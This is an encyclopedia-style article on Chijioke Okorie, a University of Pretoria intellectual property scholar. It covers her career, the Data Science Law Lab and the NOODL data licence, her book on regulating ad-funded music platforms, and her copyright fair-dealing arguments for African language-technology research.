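# Chijioke Okorie: intellectual property lawyer and scholar of data law at the University of Pretoria

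## Career, the Data Science Law Lab and present roles

Chijioke Ifeoma Okorie is a Nigerian-trained lawyer and an associate professor in the Department of Private Law at the University of Pretoria in South Africa. She works on intellectual property (IP), the legal rights over creative works, inventions, designs and brand names. Most of her writing concerns copyright, which gives the creator of a song, book or news article the exclusive right, for a limited time, to copy the work and control certain other uses. She founded and leads the Data Science Law Lab, a research group at Pretoria that studies how the law affects people who collect and use data in Africa.

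Her doctoral thesis and her 2020 book dealt with music platforms funded by advertising. She later turned to data and to the question of when African researchers can rely on copyright exceptions, which allow certain uses of a protected work without the owner's permission. Where no exception applies, a researcher needs a licence, which is the owner's permission for a use that would otherwise infringe copyright. In 2024 Okorie and Melissa Omino, a lawyer at Strathmore University in Nairobi, designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), whose terms differ for users in developing and high-income countries.

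### Legal practice and training

Okorie took her first law degree at Nnamdi Azikiwe University in Awka, Nigeria, and joined the Nigerian Bar in 2006, according to *Chijioke Okorie*, a biography from the Open African Innovation Research network (Open AIR). She has belonged to the network since her postdoctoral years. Most of her lecturers at Awka also worked as lawyers or judges, and their example drew her towards academic life, according to the University of Pretoria profile *‘If you don’t ask, the answer will always be no’* (2024). Her interest in IP came from her siblings, who are Afrobeat musicians and for whom artists' rights matter in their work.

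Okorie first practised law, becoming a senior associate at a commercial firm in Lagos, which the speaker's biography for a later talk, Okorie (2023), *Data Science Needs Law*, identifies as CLP Legal. In 2014 she founded a consultancy, Penguide Advisory. According to McKitten (2019), *The IPKat welcomes first Africa correspondent*, it began by advising people in the IP, entertainment and technology businesses on law, strategy and contracts. Okorie is still its lead advisor, so she has never entirely left practice. Open AIR reports that her clients there now include governments, public agencies, companies, non-profit organisations and entrepreneurs. Penguide also features in the first product of her largest research grant, discussed below.

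She has a master's degree in internet law and policy from the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. After working in and around the Nigerian music industry, she began a PhD at the University of Cape Town in 2015 under Caroline Ncube, who holds a national research chair in intellectual property, innovation and development there. Her thesis, *Open and freemium music business models in Africa*, covered both copyright and competition law. ("Freemium" services offer a free basic version and charge for a better one.) Lakpini (2020), in *Book Launch*, reported Ncube's remark that Okorie had "finished in record time". Okorie held the doctorate by January 2019, within about four years of starting.

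### Writing for practitioners

Okorie also blogged a good deal while practising law and studying for her degrees. In 2013 she began contributing to Afro-IP, a blog on IP across Africa. Some of her posts there were simple announcements. In *World IP Day 2021 Free Workshop Event* (Okorie, 2021), for example, she advertised a free session in which lawyers would explain IP valuation, finance and licensing to small businesses and answer their questions. She was one of the speakers.

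On 31 January 2019, The IPKat, a widely read IP law blog, introduced Okorie as its first Africa correspondent. The appointment was for six months, according to McKitten, but the University of Pretoria reported in July 2024 that she was still writing for the blog a few times a month, often about music and copyright. She also wrote a review of the year 2021 with Chuks-Okeke and two other co-authors. *Round-up of IP decisions and legislative reforms in Africa 2021* covers judgments and law reform in copyright, trade marks and patents.

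It is less certain whether she still holds the IPKat post. The Carnegie Endowment's *Chijioke Okorie*, an undated biography, lists it. The fuller biographies that Open AIR and her present funder have published since her promotion omit it, perhaps only to make room for other details.

### From Cape Town to Pretoria

Okorie stayed in Cape Town as the first postdoctoral fellow under Ncube's chair in 2019 and 2020. In those years she also worked as editorial assistant of the South African Intellectual Property Law Journal, whose *Editors* page lists the dates for both positions. She also held a Queen Elizabeth scholarship, a Canadian-funded award for early-career researchers, with Open AIR.

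By 16 April 2021 Okorie was a lecturer at the University of Pretoria, and she listed herself as a lecturer and researcher at its Centre for Intellectual Property Law. She therefore moved there between 2020 and April 2021. She taught IP to undergraduates and postgraduates, and the university credits her with research funding in this period from a wide range of sources, including the EU's Coimbra Group, the Volkswagen Foundation and a project called Right to Research.

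In 2024 South Africa's National Research Foundation (NRF), the state body that funds and grades academic research, gave Okorie a C2 rating. The C band is for established researchers whose work has quality and impact. First-time applicants more often receive a Y or a P, the grades for promising young academics. "It's something I carry like a badge of honour," she told the University of Pretoria. She was still a lecturer at the time, but within months the university promoted her to associate professor, in the round it published as *December 2024 and January 2025 Academic Promotions*. Vukosi Marivate, the computer scientist with whom she works most closely, became a full professor in the same round.

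She also rose from editorial assistant to associate editor at the South African Intellectual Property Law Journal. The journal lists her term as associate editor as 2022 to 2025, which would mean it has ended, but she has probably stayed on. The journal's entry still describes her as a lecturer, so nobody has updated it since her promotion, and both Open AIR and AI4D's *Chijioke Okorie*, a biography from the programme that funds her present project, refer to the editorship in the present tense.

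### The Data Science Law Lab

Okorie founded the Data Science Law Lab in late 2022, partly to bring her research and postgraduate teaching together. She also founded it on the view that African countries have their own circumstances and priorities, and that lawyers who want to support data science there have to apply the law with those in mind.

The practical effect is clearest in natural language processing (NLP), the building of computer systems that handle human language, such as translation or speech recognition. An NLP team needs a dataset, which Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, define as a compilation of data presented in a specific manner for an identifiable purpose. For a language with little text online, the team may have to build that dataset from newspapers, broadcasts or religious books, and other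 people often own the copyright in these. The team then needs a licence or a copyright exception, but its members are usually engineers and linguists with no lawyer to ask. In her 2023 talk to data scientists, Okorie set out to identify the "pain points" at which they most need legal certainty, mainly under South African law, and to suggest how they could work with more certainty.

The Lab's researchers have since compiled a dataset on the governance of 249 African NLP projects, which two students analysed in *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets* (Gordon and Madekufamba, 2026). They classed 57% of the projects as medium risk and 37% as high risk. These risk categories are the students' own and are not a count of infringements. Much of the problem was poor documentation, including unclear copyright status, ambiguous licences and unrecorded permissions. A project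 with valid permission could presumably score badly if its team never recorded that permission. But someone who downloads such a dataset can't tell whether permission was given, which is an obstacle to lawful reuse.

Besides research and policy advice, the Lab runs an annual student competition, the Africa, Law & [Emerging] Technologies Policy Hackathon, in which teams have to solve a policy problem. The first, in July 2024, was about data privacy for children and in public health. The University of Pretoria's *Call for applications* (2024) lists Marivate's research group as co-organiser, with Pretoria's Centre for Child Law and the South African National Bioinformatics Institute among the other partners. The second was on 6 May 2025. According to the *2025 Africa Law and Emerging Technology Policy Hackathon* (2025), postgraduates worked in mixed teams on the dealings between local inventors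 and the Companies and Intellectual Property Commission, the office that registers patents and trade marks in South Africa.

Mozilla and Meta provided most of the Lab's funding in its first years. Mozilla chose the Lab as one of five winners of an infrastructure fund, from over 250 applications across 54 countries. The award was worth up to $50,000, and Okorie was the only recipient from Africa, according to the University of Pretoria's *Data Futures Lab welcomes 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees* (2024). It paid for work on a new data licence, which became NOODL. Meta gave $50,000 for 14 months of research and policy discussion on AI from an African perspective, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, came to Pretoria for one of the events in March 2024.

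Meta builds language models, so it has a commercial interest in how African countries regulate the use of data. Okorie and Omino disclose the support from both funders in their 2025 article. The article argues that companies in rich countries, which include Meta, should give something back for African datasets. This position goes against Meta's commercial interest, which may ease readers' worries about the funder's influence.

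Data Science for Social Impact, Marivate's research group in Pretoria's computer science department, is one of two groups that have worked with the Lab almost from the start. Marivate also heads the university's African Institute of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence, according to The Citizen's *Google donates $1 million to the University of Pretoria*. His group hosted Okorie's 2023 talk, ran the first hackathon with her and helped to draft NOODL. It has also used the licence for the collection of South African technical terms that he and his colleagues describe in *Mafoko* (2025). The arrangement is valuable for Okorie, a lawyer who writes about data scientists, because the group can quickly tell her whether a legal solution is useful to them.

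Omino directs the other group, the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) at Strathmore University. Omino works on digital copyright, AI and access to medicines, and CIPIT advises on AI policy in East Africa. Its staff drafted NOODL with the two Pretoria groups and several African dataset creators, and CIPIT's *NOODL* records that the centre and the Lab launched it at a joint workshop in Dakar in September 2024.

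### The Open AIR project on intellectual property and AI

In 2025 Canada's International Development Research Centre awarded the Lab a grant several times larger than the Mozilla and Meta awards combined. Open AIR's accounts (2026) give the exact figure as CAD 744,300, though people usually quote it as CAD 750,000. The grant funds *Catalysing AI's Potential in Africa through IP Innovation*, a project that runs from 2025 to 2028 with Okorie as principal investigator. It is part of Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), a programme the centre runs with the British foreign ministry.

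Open AIR is a network of about 150 researchers, with hubs at six institutions in Cairo, Nigeria, Nairobi, Cape Town, Johannesburg and Ottawa. Pretoria is not a hub, but the network let the Lab hold and manage the grant, partly to spread its administration beyond the hubs. Okorie's co-lead is Teshager Dagne of York University in Toronto, who holds a research chair in governing AI. York's share is $167,000, according to the university's *York joins global research effort on innovation in Africa* (2025). Ncube, formerly Okorie's doctoral supervisor, is on the team and sits on its advisory group with Jeremy de Beer of the University of Ottawa.

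The case for the project is that African governments now mention IP in their AI strategies but have not worked out what it should do there. They have not settled who owns training data, whether its creators should be paid, or who, if anyone, has rights in what an AI system produces. Okorie told IT-Online that African developers work in "legal and policy environments that were never designed with AI in mind". Her team divides the research into three themes. The first is the law itself, including authorship, inventorship and the use of data to train models. The second is community knowledge, such as traditional knowledge, and who should govern data drawn from it. The third is business, including whether IP rules help or hinder companies that want to expand AI products in fields such as health or farming.

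Open AIR's *Artificial intelligence and IP* commits the team to outputs specific enough to check in 2028: at least five major handbooks, guides or similar works, fifteen detailed case studies and up to fifty short profiles of African AI initiatives. The researchers are also to work directly with at least five national and two regional IP offices. This may be the hardest commitment to meet, because it depends on officials as well as scholars. Okorie has some relevant background, having published on how the African Regional Intellectual Property Organisation, which serves some twenty countries from Harare, registers industrial designs. She and three colleagues have also surveyed copyright exceptions and digital preservation across its member states.

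The team launched the project in Pretoria on 25 February 2026. The programme in the University of Pretoria's *Project Launch* included a roundtable of African IP regulators. The team also presented its first study there and published it online in March. The *State of intellectual property governance of artificial intelligence in Africa Report* (2026) covers ten countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, Namibia and Zimbabwe. It compares how their copyright, trade mark and patent laws apply at each stage of building and using an AI system, and how far national AI strategies address the gaps. Its authors are affiliated with the University of Pretoria and Penguide Advisory, so Okorie's consultancy has also contributed to the academic work. The study provides a baseline, and case studies of how these laws affect actual companies and communities are meant to build on it.

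Okorie has a smaller role in a second Open AIR project, on IP and climate technology, which runs until 2032 under two Ottawa professors. Outside her own projects, she gave a keynote in 2025 that discussed agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The University of Cape Town's *The 2nd Conference on the State of Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) reports that she argued the law will hold the individuals responsible for such systems liable, and that they could be imprisoned.

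## How music platforms funded by advertising should be regulated

Okorie began her doctorate when free music streaming was still fairly new. At the launch of her book in 2020, Lakpini reported, she recalled wanting to find out who was earning the money and whether the musicians knew about it and had access to it. In her thesis, *Open and Freemium Music Business Models in Africa* (2018), Okorie asked how South Africa and Nigeria could use copyright and competition law to regulate companies that give music away and sell advertising around it. She developed the thesis into *Multi-sided Music Platforms and the Law*, published by Routledge in 2020, which added privacy law and kept the main proposals on copyright and competition.

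A multi-sided platform is a business that brings together two or more groups of customers. Okorie (2020), in *Book Symposium Introduction*, describes a multi-sided music platform as one where copyright owners distribute their music for free, the public listens for free, and advertisers pay the platform for access to both groups. The examples in her thesis include YouTube, SoundCloud, Facebook and the Nigerian site NotJustOk. She leaves out paid subscription services because they upload the music themselves under licences negotiated with the owners.

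### One song on a free platform

One of Okorie's examples is "Nwa Baby" by the Nigerian singer Flavour, which anyone could hear on YouTube or NotJustOk without paying. The words, tune, recording, cover picture and video of such a track usually each have their own copyright. Copyright law applies because every upload makes a copy of the song. Uploaders accept terms that the platform alone has written, give it a worldwide, royalty-free licence and confirm that they own the rights. If they don't, the real owner has to find the copy and ask the platform to remove it. Some Nigerian sites, including NotJustOk, also upload music themselves and treat the owner's silence as consent, which Okorie considers risky.

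Besides storing the file, the platform makes the song searchable, recommends it, and plays it automatically after similar songs. Okorie's copyright argument depends on these acts because the platform performs them itself, for profit. The platform also counts plays and records what each listener chooses, and it uses this information to target advertisements at particular people. Privacy law governs that use of personal data.

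When a company pays to advertise alongside a song, what the copyright owner receives depends on the platform's terms, and competition law may apply if those terms are unfair to weaker businesses. In 2018 YouTube relied on Content ID, a system that compares each upload with reference copies supplied by copyright owners. When it found a match, the owner could mute the video, block it, leave it up and track its views, or allow advertising. Only advertising brought in money, which Google shared with the owner. But Google let only owners with exclusive rights in a fairly large catalogue use Content ID directly. A smaller label had to go through an aggregator, a company that deals with YouTube for many owners. NotJustOk also sold advertising, but it shared none of the revenue.

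So the platform gets the money first, and a musician may get a share if the platform's terms allow it. The thesis has less information about how much African musicians received, or how many understood the system. Okorie collected no new data on this, because platforms and most copyright owners keep their deals confidential. *Multi-sided music platforms and the Law* (Okorie, 2020), her account of a panel she organised in Lagos, contains a hint about the musicians' knowledge. Muna Martins, who managed the music company Freeme Digital, told the panel that artists and labels needed to understand how platforms generate and distribute revenue, and to take their payment reports seriously.

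Okorie used the platforms' published terms and what they had said or admitted in court, rather than interviews. This is probably why the book has appendices on two lawsuits. In *PRS v SoundCloud*, a British society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers complained that SoundCloud was streaming its members' music without a licence. SoundCloud's written defence described its search tools, playlists and promotion of songs in detail, which gave Okorie a first-hand account of how such a platform uses music. The two sides settled in 2015 and agreed a licence, so the court never decided whether SoundCloud had needed one.

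The other appendix is on *Attrakt v Google*, an Italian case. Google ended its contract with Attrakt and cut off the company's access, which Okorie says destroyed Attrakt's business. She uses the case to show how much power a platform has over a business that depends on it. Neither claimant was an African musician, so the cases are better evidence of how platforms operate than of the harm they do in Nigeria or South Africa.

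### Why independent musicians may lose out

Three companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, dominate the recorded music business worldwide. Sony opened in Nigeria only in 2016 and Universal in 2017, and most of the labels and music publishers in both countries are small independents. Okorie points out that SoundCloud and YouTube signed licences with large copyright owners after those owners sued them. A small label can rarely afford to sue. If it also fails to qualify for a share of the advertising revenue, its songs may draw an audience for the platform but earn the label nothing. Okorie fears that such labels will close and that people will invest less in new music.

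The platforms can reply that they give artists free publicity. Labels used to spend heavily to get new songs heard, and a high play count can now bring an artist concert bookings and advertising contracts. Okorie accepts this. She said at the book launch that artists were keen to be on NotJustOk for the exposure, and she wants listening to remain free. But the platform also controls the publicity. If it takes a song down, the artist loses the play count and perhaps the bookings it would have brought.

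### Unlicensed uploads and the copyright reforms

Safe-harbour rules limit a platform's liability for what its users upload, usually on condition that it promptly removes infringing copies when an owner complains. The United States and the EU have had such rules for over twenty years. In 2018 South Africa's version protected only members of a government-approved industry body, and Nigeria had no safe harbour, although a draft bill would have introduced one.

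These rules leave most of the policing to copyright owners. In *Viacom v YouTube*, American judges held that YouTube could lose its protection only if it knew about particular infringing videos. General knowledge that users uploaded such videos was not enough. A small label may therefore have to search several sites repeatedly for its own songs.

Many people in the music industry therefore wanted to narrow the safe harbours. The EU was considering the "value gap" proposal, named after the gap between what platforms earn from music and what they pay for it. The proposal has since become law as Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, which obliges certain platforms to obtain licences, as Rosati (2020) notes in *Multi-sided Music Platforms and the Law*, a review of Okorie's book.

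Okorie advised South Africa and Nigeria against copying the proposal. She argued that safe harbours deal with what users do and help keep the internet open. Changing them would not settle what a platform owes for its own use of a song it already hosts. She also thought the industry was too attached to charging for each copy, when the money now comes from reaching an audience.

Okorie instead proposes defining the right of communication to the public, the copyright owner's exclusive right to transmit a work to an audience. International treaties already provide for this right, but neither country's copyright statute clearly defined its scope. She would extend it to platforms that organise and promote music in order to sell advertising, but not to private use. She took the idea from the EU's highest court, which in 2017 applied the right to the operators of the file-sharing site The Pirate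 Bay, even though users had supplied the files.

Okorie doubted that a clearer right would be enough. Germany and Spain had given news publishers a new right against online services that reused their articles, but the publishers had to license their work for free or risk losing the service. She therefore also proposed a compulsory licence. A platform could use any song without the owner's permission, but it would have to pay the owner a rate set by a tribunal.

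Nigeria's draft copyright bill of 2015 already had a scheme like this for performers and producers of recordings. Okorie wanted to extend it to other owners of music rights, such as songwriters. She preferred a tribunal to collecting societies, the bodies that license music for many owners at once, because a society with a monopoly might abuse its power over prices. She still thought these societies could help protect owners if they became better organised.

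A compulsory licence is probably the most useful of her proposals for a small label, which would no longer have to negotiate with Google. But it wouldn't compel a platform to carry anyone's music. If the rate were high, a platform could drop the less popular songs or leave the country, which is much the same threat the news publishers faced.

### Competition law and economic dependence

South Africa's Competition Act prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. Someone who complains about a platform generally has to define a market, show that the platform dominates it, and show that the harm to competition outweighs any benefits. This is hard to do when the public gets music for free, and the closure of one small label may not count as harm to a whole market.

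One of the Act's stated aims is to give small businesses a fair opportunity to take part in the economy. But in *Sasol Oil v Nationwide Poles* (2005), the Competition Appeal Court largely refused to relax the usual test for a small business. Nigeria had no general competition statute when Okorie wrote, and the bill before its legislature contained a similar test.

She recommended that both countries prohibit the abuse of economic dependence. A business is economically dependent if it has no reasonable alternative to a particular trading partner, even if that partner doesn't dominate the market. France has such a rule but also requires harm to the market, which in Okorie's view brings back the original difficulty. She preferred the approach in Germany, Italy and Japan, where unfairly restricting the weaker business's freedom can be enough. Under such a rule, a platform might break the law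 if it earned advertising money from everybody's songs but shared it with only a few selected owners.

She also suggested a code of practice under which platforms would give artists a verifiable record of their plays and followers, and pay any undisputed sums before ending a contract. After removing a song, a platform could also leave up a still image and the last play count, so that the artist could keep using the count to attract work. Platforms could adopt most of these measures without a new statute.

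A label may struggle to prove that it depends on any one platform, because it can put the same song on several at once, as "Nwa Baby" shows. But there was some support for Okorie's view at the Lagos panel. A musician in the audience asked what artists were afraid of, given that they could enforce their rights in court. According to Okorie, the film-maker Ekene Som Mekwunye answered that suing the companies that distribute your work was "economic suicide". That suggests real dependence, but it also means that artists might not dare to use a new right to complain. The rule would work better if regulators opened cases themselves, and Okorie argues in the thesis that an investigation, with the threat of a large fine, may be enough to change a platform's behaviour.

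### Privacy

The thesis left privacy out to keep the subject manageable, but the book gives it a chapter. Copyright owners' interest in knowing what platforms do with their songs conflicts with listeners' expectation of some privacy. Okorie said at the launch that privacy law was still in its infancy in both countries. According to Oriakhogba (2020), in *Book Symposium*, Okorie concluded in the book that privacy law might do little for copyright owners whose data the platforms hold, since these owners are often companies.

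Her remedy is again mainly competition law. The rule on economic dependence would cover a platform's privacy terms as well as its copyright terms, and competition authorities would work with other regulators. None of the three legislative changes that Oriakhogba lists would amend a privacy statute. The book therefore seems to offer musicians more than it offers listeners, whose data the platforms use to sell advertising.

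### Reception

Afronomicslaw, a website on international economic law and Africa, held a symposium on the book in April and May 2020. The most critical review was by Veit Erlmann, an anthropologist and music scholar at the University of Texas at Austin. Erlmann (2020), in *Book Symposium*, found the book rigorous and well argued but doubted its premise that copyright should balance the interests of owners and the public for the good of society. Erlmann argued that this assumes a society held together by things like wage labour, social insurance and citizenship, which never included everyone in most colonies. Erlmann also argued that platforms turn listeners into unpaid producers of data, which blurs the usual distinction between authors and consumers.

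Erlmann suggested that governments might go further than Okorie proposed, by breaking up the largest platforms or extending to artists the cash payments that South Africa and Namibia already make to some citizens. Cash payments would at least reach musicians whom the platforms refuse to pay. Nigeria or South Africa would find it much harder to break up a foreign company than to change their own copyright laws.

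Desmond Oriakhogba, a law lecturer at the University of Benin in Nigeria, had no reservations and called the book ground-breaking. Caroline Ncube, who supervised Okorie, also co-supervised Oriakhogba's thesis. *Strengthening the Regulation Regimes for Collecting Societies in South Africa and Nigeria* (Oriakhogba, 2018) considers whether competition law could help to regulate those societies in the two countries.

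In *Book Symposium*, Ayoyemi Lawal-Arowolo (2020) of Babcock University in Nigeria welcomed the African focus but thought that Okorie should have looked for African justifications for copyright, since the usual ones are European. Lawal-Arowolo believes that African musicians mostly make music to earn money and care little about copyright, citing how few notify the Nigerian Copyright Commission of their songs. This is weak evidence, because copyright doesn't depend on registration. But poor records would make Okorie's compulsory licence harder to run, because platforms would need to know whom to pay.

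Eleonora Rosati, a copyright scholar at Stockholm University, welcomed the book because it concentrates on one kind of platform, treats several fields of law together, takes an African point of view, and is practically useful to lawyers and courts. Rosati raised no objections. Okorie's thesis had drawn on Rosati's analysis of the Pirate Bay judgment, so it is not surprising that they agree on much.

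Okorie introduced the symposium herself, and there seem to be no independent reviews in academic journals. She didn't reply to Erlmann or Lawal-Arowolo in her closing post, which was about the Lagos panel. She wrote in that post that her research had moved on to how Nigeria and South Africa might restructure the courts that hear copyright cases.

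## When researchers may use copyright material as data

Okorie's later work on copyright is about people who build language technology. Her main claim is that in both South Africa and Nigeria, researchers at a public university may train language models on a public broadcaster's news without a licence. No court in either country has ruled on this.

### Why language datasets raise copyright questions

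A team that builds a language dataset first copies text or recordings and converts them into a format software can read. People or programs then label the material, for example by marking place names. The team trains a model on the result and often shares the dataset with other researchers.

Copyright covers adapting a work as well as copying it, and in South Africa adaptation includes translation. Okorie (2025) argues in *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research* that labelling can also be adaptation, because it may involve interpreting the text. Sharing the dataset makes more copies. So each step may need a licence or an exception.

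African researchers have lost an important dataset, JW300, because of copyright. It contained text in 343 languages from publications of the Jehovah's Witnesses. Masakhane, a grassroots network of African NLP researchers, used it to build 45 models that translate from English into 32 African languages. The Jehovah's Witnesses refused to license the material, so Masakhane and others had to stop using it. Okorie and Marivate (2024) report in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* that the withdrawal had a major impact on NLP for African languages.

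Vukosi Marivate's group in Pretoria spent several years asking the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC), the country's public broadcaster, to let it use text, audio and video from SABC's news website. At a conference in January 2023, a former SABC board member suggested that staff were afraid of giving away something SABC could sell later. The former board member said SABC got about 80% of its revenue from commercial sources and only 3% from the state.

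The group sent SABC a written proposal that April. According to the group, SABC was then willing to grant a free licence, but only if SABC owned any translations and labelled datasets from the research.

### Fair dealing, fair use and the Copyright Amendment Bill

Fair dealing covers only the purposes that a statute names, while fair use can cover any purpose. Under either rule, the use still has to be fair.

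South Africa's *Copyright Act, 1978* permits fair dealing with a literary or musical work for research or private study, personal or private use, criticism or review, and reporting current events. The same purposes apply to broadcasts. For sound recordings and films, however, Okorie lists only criticism, review and news reporting as permitted purposes. The absence of research from that list matters a great deal to anyone working on speech.

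Nigeria's 2022 Act keeps the name "fair dealing" but works more like fair use. It puts the words "such as" before its list of purposes, so a court could accept others. It is stricter than South African law on research. The old Nigerian Act listed "research", but the new one lists "non-commercial" research, as The IPKat's *Nigeria amends its Copyright Act to ratify outstanding copyright treaties* (2023) pointed out. A Nigerian court must consider four factors in deciding whether a use is fair: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user took, and the effect on the work's market or value.

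The Nigerian Act also protects its exceptions. Section 20(3) cancels any licence term that would limit an exception, and section 50(7) lets people get around a technical lock to use one, according to EIFL's *What can libraries in Nigeria do under 2022 Copyright Act*.

South Africa's Copyright Amendment Bill would replace fair dealing with fair use. Its list of purposes is open-ended and includes research of any kind, and its four factors are much like Nigeria's. The chair of the parliamentary committee described the approach as a middle ground based on Singapore's law, according to SAnews' *Trade, Industry Committee adopts copyright bills* (2018).

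Parliament passed the Bill in 2019. The president sent it back in 2020 and, after Parliament resubmitted it in 2024, referred it to the Constitutional Court. On 26 June 2026 the court upheld the fair use provision against the president's objections and struck down five subsections on copying for education, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026).

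The judgment didn't bring the Bill into force, so for now South African researchers can rely only on the 1978 Act. Parliament must deal with the invalid provisions before the Bill can take effect, as the music rights organisation SAMRO (2026) told its members. The Bill was still not law in October 2026, when Broughton (2026) reported in *Blind SA Takes Minister to Court Over Access to World Libraries* on a dispute about whether South Africa had to wait for it before joining a copyright treaty.

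### Okorie's argument for using broadcasters' data

Okorie's 2025 article is about researchers in public institutions who use material held by public bodies. She takes the Pretoria group's proposal to SABC as her test case and argues that the group didn't need SABC's licence.

She begins by accepting much of SABC's position. Copyright probably protects its news, and training a model on the news involves copying it. The group would therefore infringe copyright unless an exception applied.

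She then argues that the group's work is research. Courts in South Africa and Nigeria have never interpreted "research" in their copyright statutes, so she relies on Canadian decisions, which those courts may follow but don't have to. In *CCH v Law Society* (2004), the Canadian Supreme Court gave the word a large and liberal meaning that included lawyers looking up material for paying clients. In *SOCAN v Bell* (2012), it held that people who listened to previews of songs before buying them were also doing research. If that is research, building a language model at a university seems to be research too. This is probably the safest part of her argument.

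The use must also be fair. Okorie applies Nigeria's four factors to both countries, because South African judges have considered similar ones. The group's purpose was non-commercial, and nobody would watch or read its labelled files as news. She also cites *Bartz v Anthropic*, in which an American court called using books to train a language model "quintessentially transformative". On the nature of the work, she argues that material in African languages deserves to circulate widely.

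The amount taken is harder to justify, because the group wanted to copy whole works. Okorie would give that fact little weight, because NLP software has to process an entire text before anyone can tell which parts are useful, and it extracts facts and patterns instead of reproducing the text for readers.

She argues that labelled datasets don't compete with news broadcasts. She considers the effect on the market and the purpose of the use the most important factors, and accepts that serious harm to the owner's market could defeat the defence by itself. Her example of direct competition is *Thomson Reuters v Ross*, an American case about a legal search tool that competed with the publisher whose material its developer had used.

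Okorie concludes that the group's use of the news would be fair dealing and would not need a licence. She adds that whoever creates a labelled dataset owns any copyright in it, unless a contract provides otherwise. Under the usual rules on employees' work, the university could own it instead, but SABC would have no claim under copyright law alone. She recommends that researchers, in return, name their sources, license their datasets for non-commercial research, and warn users about accuracy and the limits of reuse.

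The group's proposal doesn't fit these recommendations very well. It promised to release data and models under a "permissive licence", which usually allows commercial use, but Okorie treats it as a safeguard that would confine the data to research. The proposal also aimed to help automate the production of news, and a rival newsroom could use such a tool to compete with SABC. The group could fix the licence easily, but as written the proposal is a weaker test case than Okorie suggests. She thanks Marivate for reviewing the article, and his group would benefit if courts agreed with her.

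### Example: training a speech recogniser

Suppose a university team wants to use a public broadcaster's archive to train a model that turns speech into text. The team would copy the recordings, cut them into short clips, transcribe them, train the model and perhaps share the clips.

The team would first have to find out who owns the copyright in each part of the archive. South Africa's *Copyright Act 1978* treats whoever arranged the making of a sound recording or film as its author, and the first broadcaster as the author of a broadcast. The broadcaster probably owns most of its own news programmes, including scripts by its employees. But the archive may also contain songs, and programmes by independent producers whose contracts the team would need to check. The Act counts speeches and sermons as literary works, so a politician or preacher may own the words in a recording that belongs to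 the broadcaster.

In South Africa, the team has a reasonable case for copying scripts but a much weaker one for copying the recordings, because research is not a permitted purpose for sound recordings or films. Okorie mentions this limit when she sets out the law, but her conclusion covers SABC's text, audio and video, and she doesn't explain how the research exception would apply to audio and video. This is a serious gap in her argument, at least for speech technology. The Bill would probably resolve the problem by introducing a general fair use exception. Until it becomes law, getting a licence for the recordings is much safer.

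Sharing the clips is also risky, because the South African exception is for research by "the person using the work", and a court might not extend it to a team that supplies copies for other people's research.

The team would be better placed in Nigeria, where the general exceptions apply to rights in sound recordings and broadcasts just as they do to rights in written works (Nigerian Copyright Commission, *Copyright Act, 2022*, official text, 2023). The main risk is commercial involvement. If a company paid for the work and planned to sell the recogniser, a court might decide that the research was commercial and not consider whether the use was fair.

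The Nigerian government might be able to help under another exception in the Act, which Infojustice points out. It covers uses in the public interest under the direction or control of the government or a public library. In *Realising a ‘Right’ to Research in Nigeria and South Africa* (2023), Okorie had already discussed the executive's role in making research easier.

In both countries, the team would have to comply with privacy law as well as copyright law, because a recording of someone's voice may be personal information.

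### Whether the choice of rule matters

According to Lakpini, Okorie said at her book launch in February 2020 that the choice between fair use and fair dealing might not be the real issue for South Africa. Under either rule, only a court could decide whether a particular use was fair. She added that South Africa had only one case on fair dealing, *Moneyweb v Media24*.

Moneyweb, a financial news site, sued a competitor for copying seven of its articles. The competitor copied one of them word for word and argued that this was fair dealing for reporting current events. IP-Watch's *News reports and fair dealing* (2016) explains that the competitor had to prove that its purpose was to report current events, that the use was fair, and that it had named the source. The copying was not fair, partly because the competitor published within a day, added little of its own, and produced an article likely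 to replace the original.

The judgment helps researchers on one point because, according to TechCentral, the court held that a hyperlink was substantially enough to name the source. The Pretoria group planned to credit SABC with a link to its website.

In the 2025 article, Okorie discusses another South African case from 2016, *SABC v Via Vollenhoven*. SABC had commissioned a documentary, owned the copyright under the contract, and never broadcast the film. The film-makers showed it privately and claimed fair dealing, which the court called "patently a sham". Their purpose was not permitted, so the court did not consider whether the use was fair. *Moneyweb* is therefore the only South African case she discusses in which a court applied the fairness factors.

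Okorie has since refined her 2020 view. She still thinks that fairness depends on the facts of each case and that university researchers should win under either rule, but she now identifies some practical differences between the rules. Fair use would make the list of permitted purposes open-ended, and the Bill would require South African judges to consider four particular factors, whereas at present they can choose which factors to weigh. She also says that the Bill would strengthen her interpretation.

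She is more willing now than in 2020 to tell researchers what the answer should be before any court has ruled. This helps people who can't wait for a test case, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Much would still be open to dispute even with the Bill in force. A South African academic predicts in *Fair use versus fair dealing* that its ambiguity will lead to litigation.

### The case for permission and payment

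Authors and publishers can argue that they can now sell licences to train AI, and that an exception takes this income away. Okorie acknowledges that Getty Images already sells such licences. SAMRO wants creators to have legal certainty and effective ways to earn money from their work in a market of global platforms and AI. Mareka (2026), who compares Botswana and South Africa, argues that generative AI could cause an imbalance in copyright, and considers whether owners should receive compensation for training. The Bill doesn't mention generative AI, according to Adams & Adams' *Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark But Incomplete Copyright Ruling* (2026).

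The Constitutional Court's reasons for rejecting the education provisions give owners a stronger argument. The majority held that these provisions ignored the legitimate business of publishing textbooks and shifted the state's duty to fund learning materials onto copyright owners. SABC could similarly argue that if South Africa wants free language data for research, the state could pay for it, instead of expecting a broadcaster that gets 3% of its revenue from the state to give up a possible source of income. The comparison isn't exact, since the same judges upheld fair use, and one judge would have kept the education provisions as well.

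Okorie's answer depends largely on who the parties are. She accepts that SABC could have a market for licences but argues that a public broadcaster shouldn't exploit it at the expense of research. She also thinks its statutory duty to make its content accessible would prevent it from charging the public for such a service. Her argument is persuasive as policy but less clearly correct as law, because SABC has commercial income and has gone to court to enforce its copyright.

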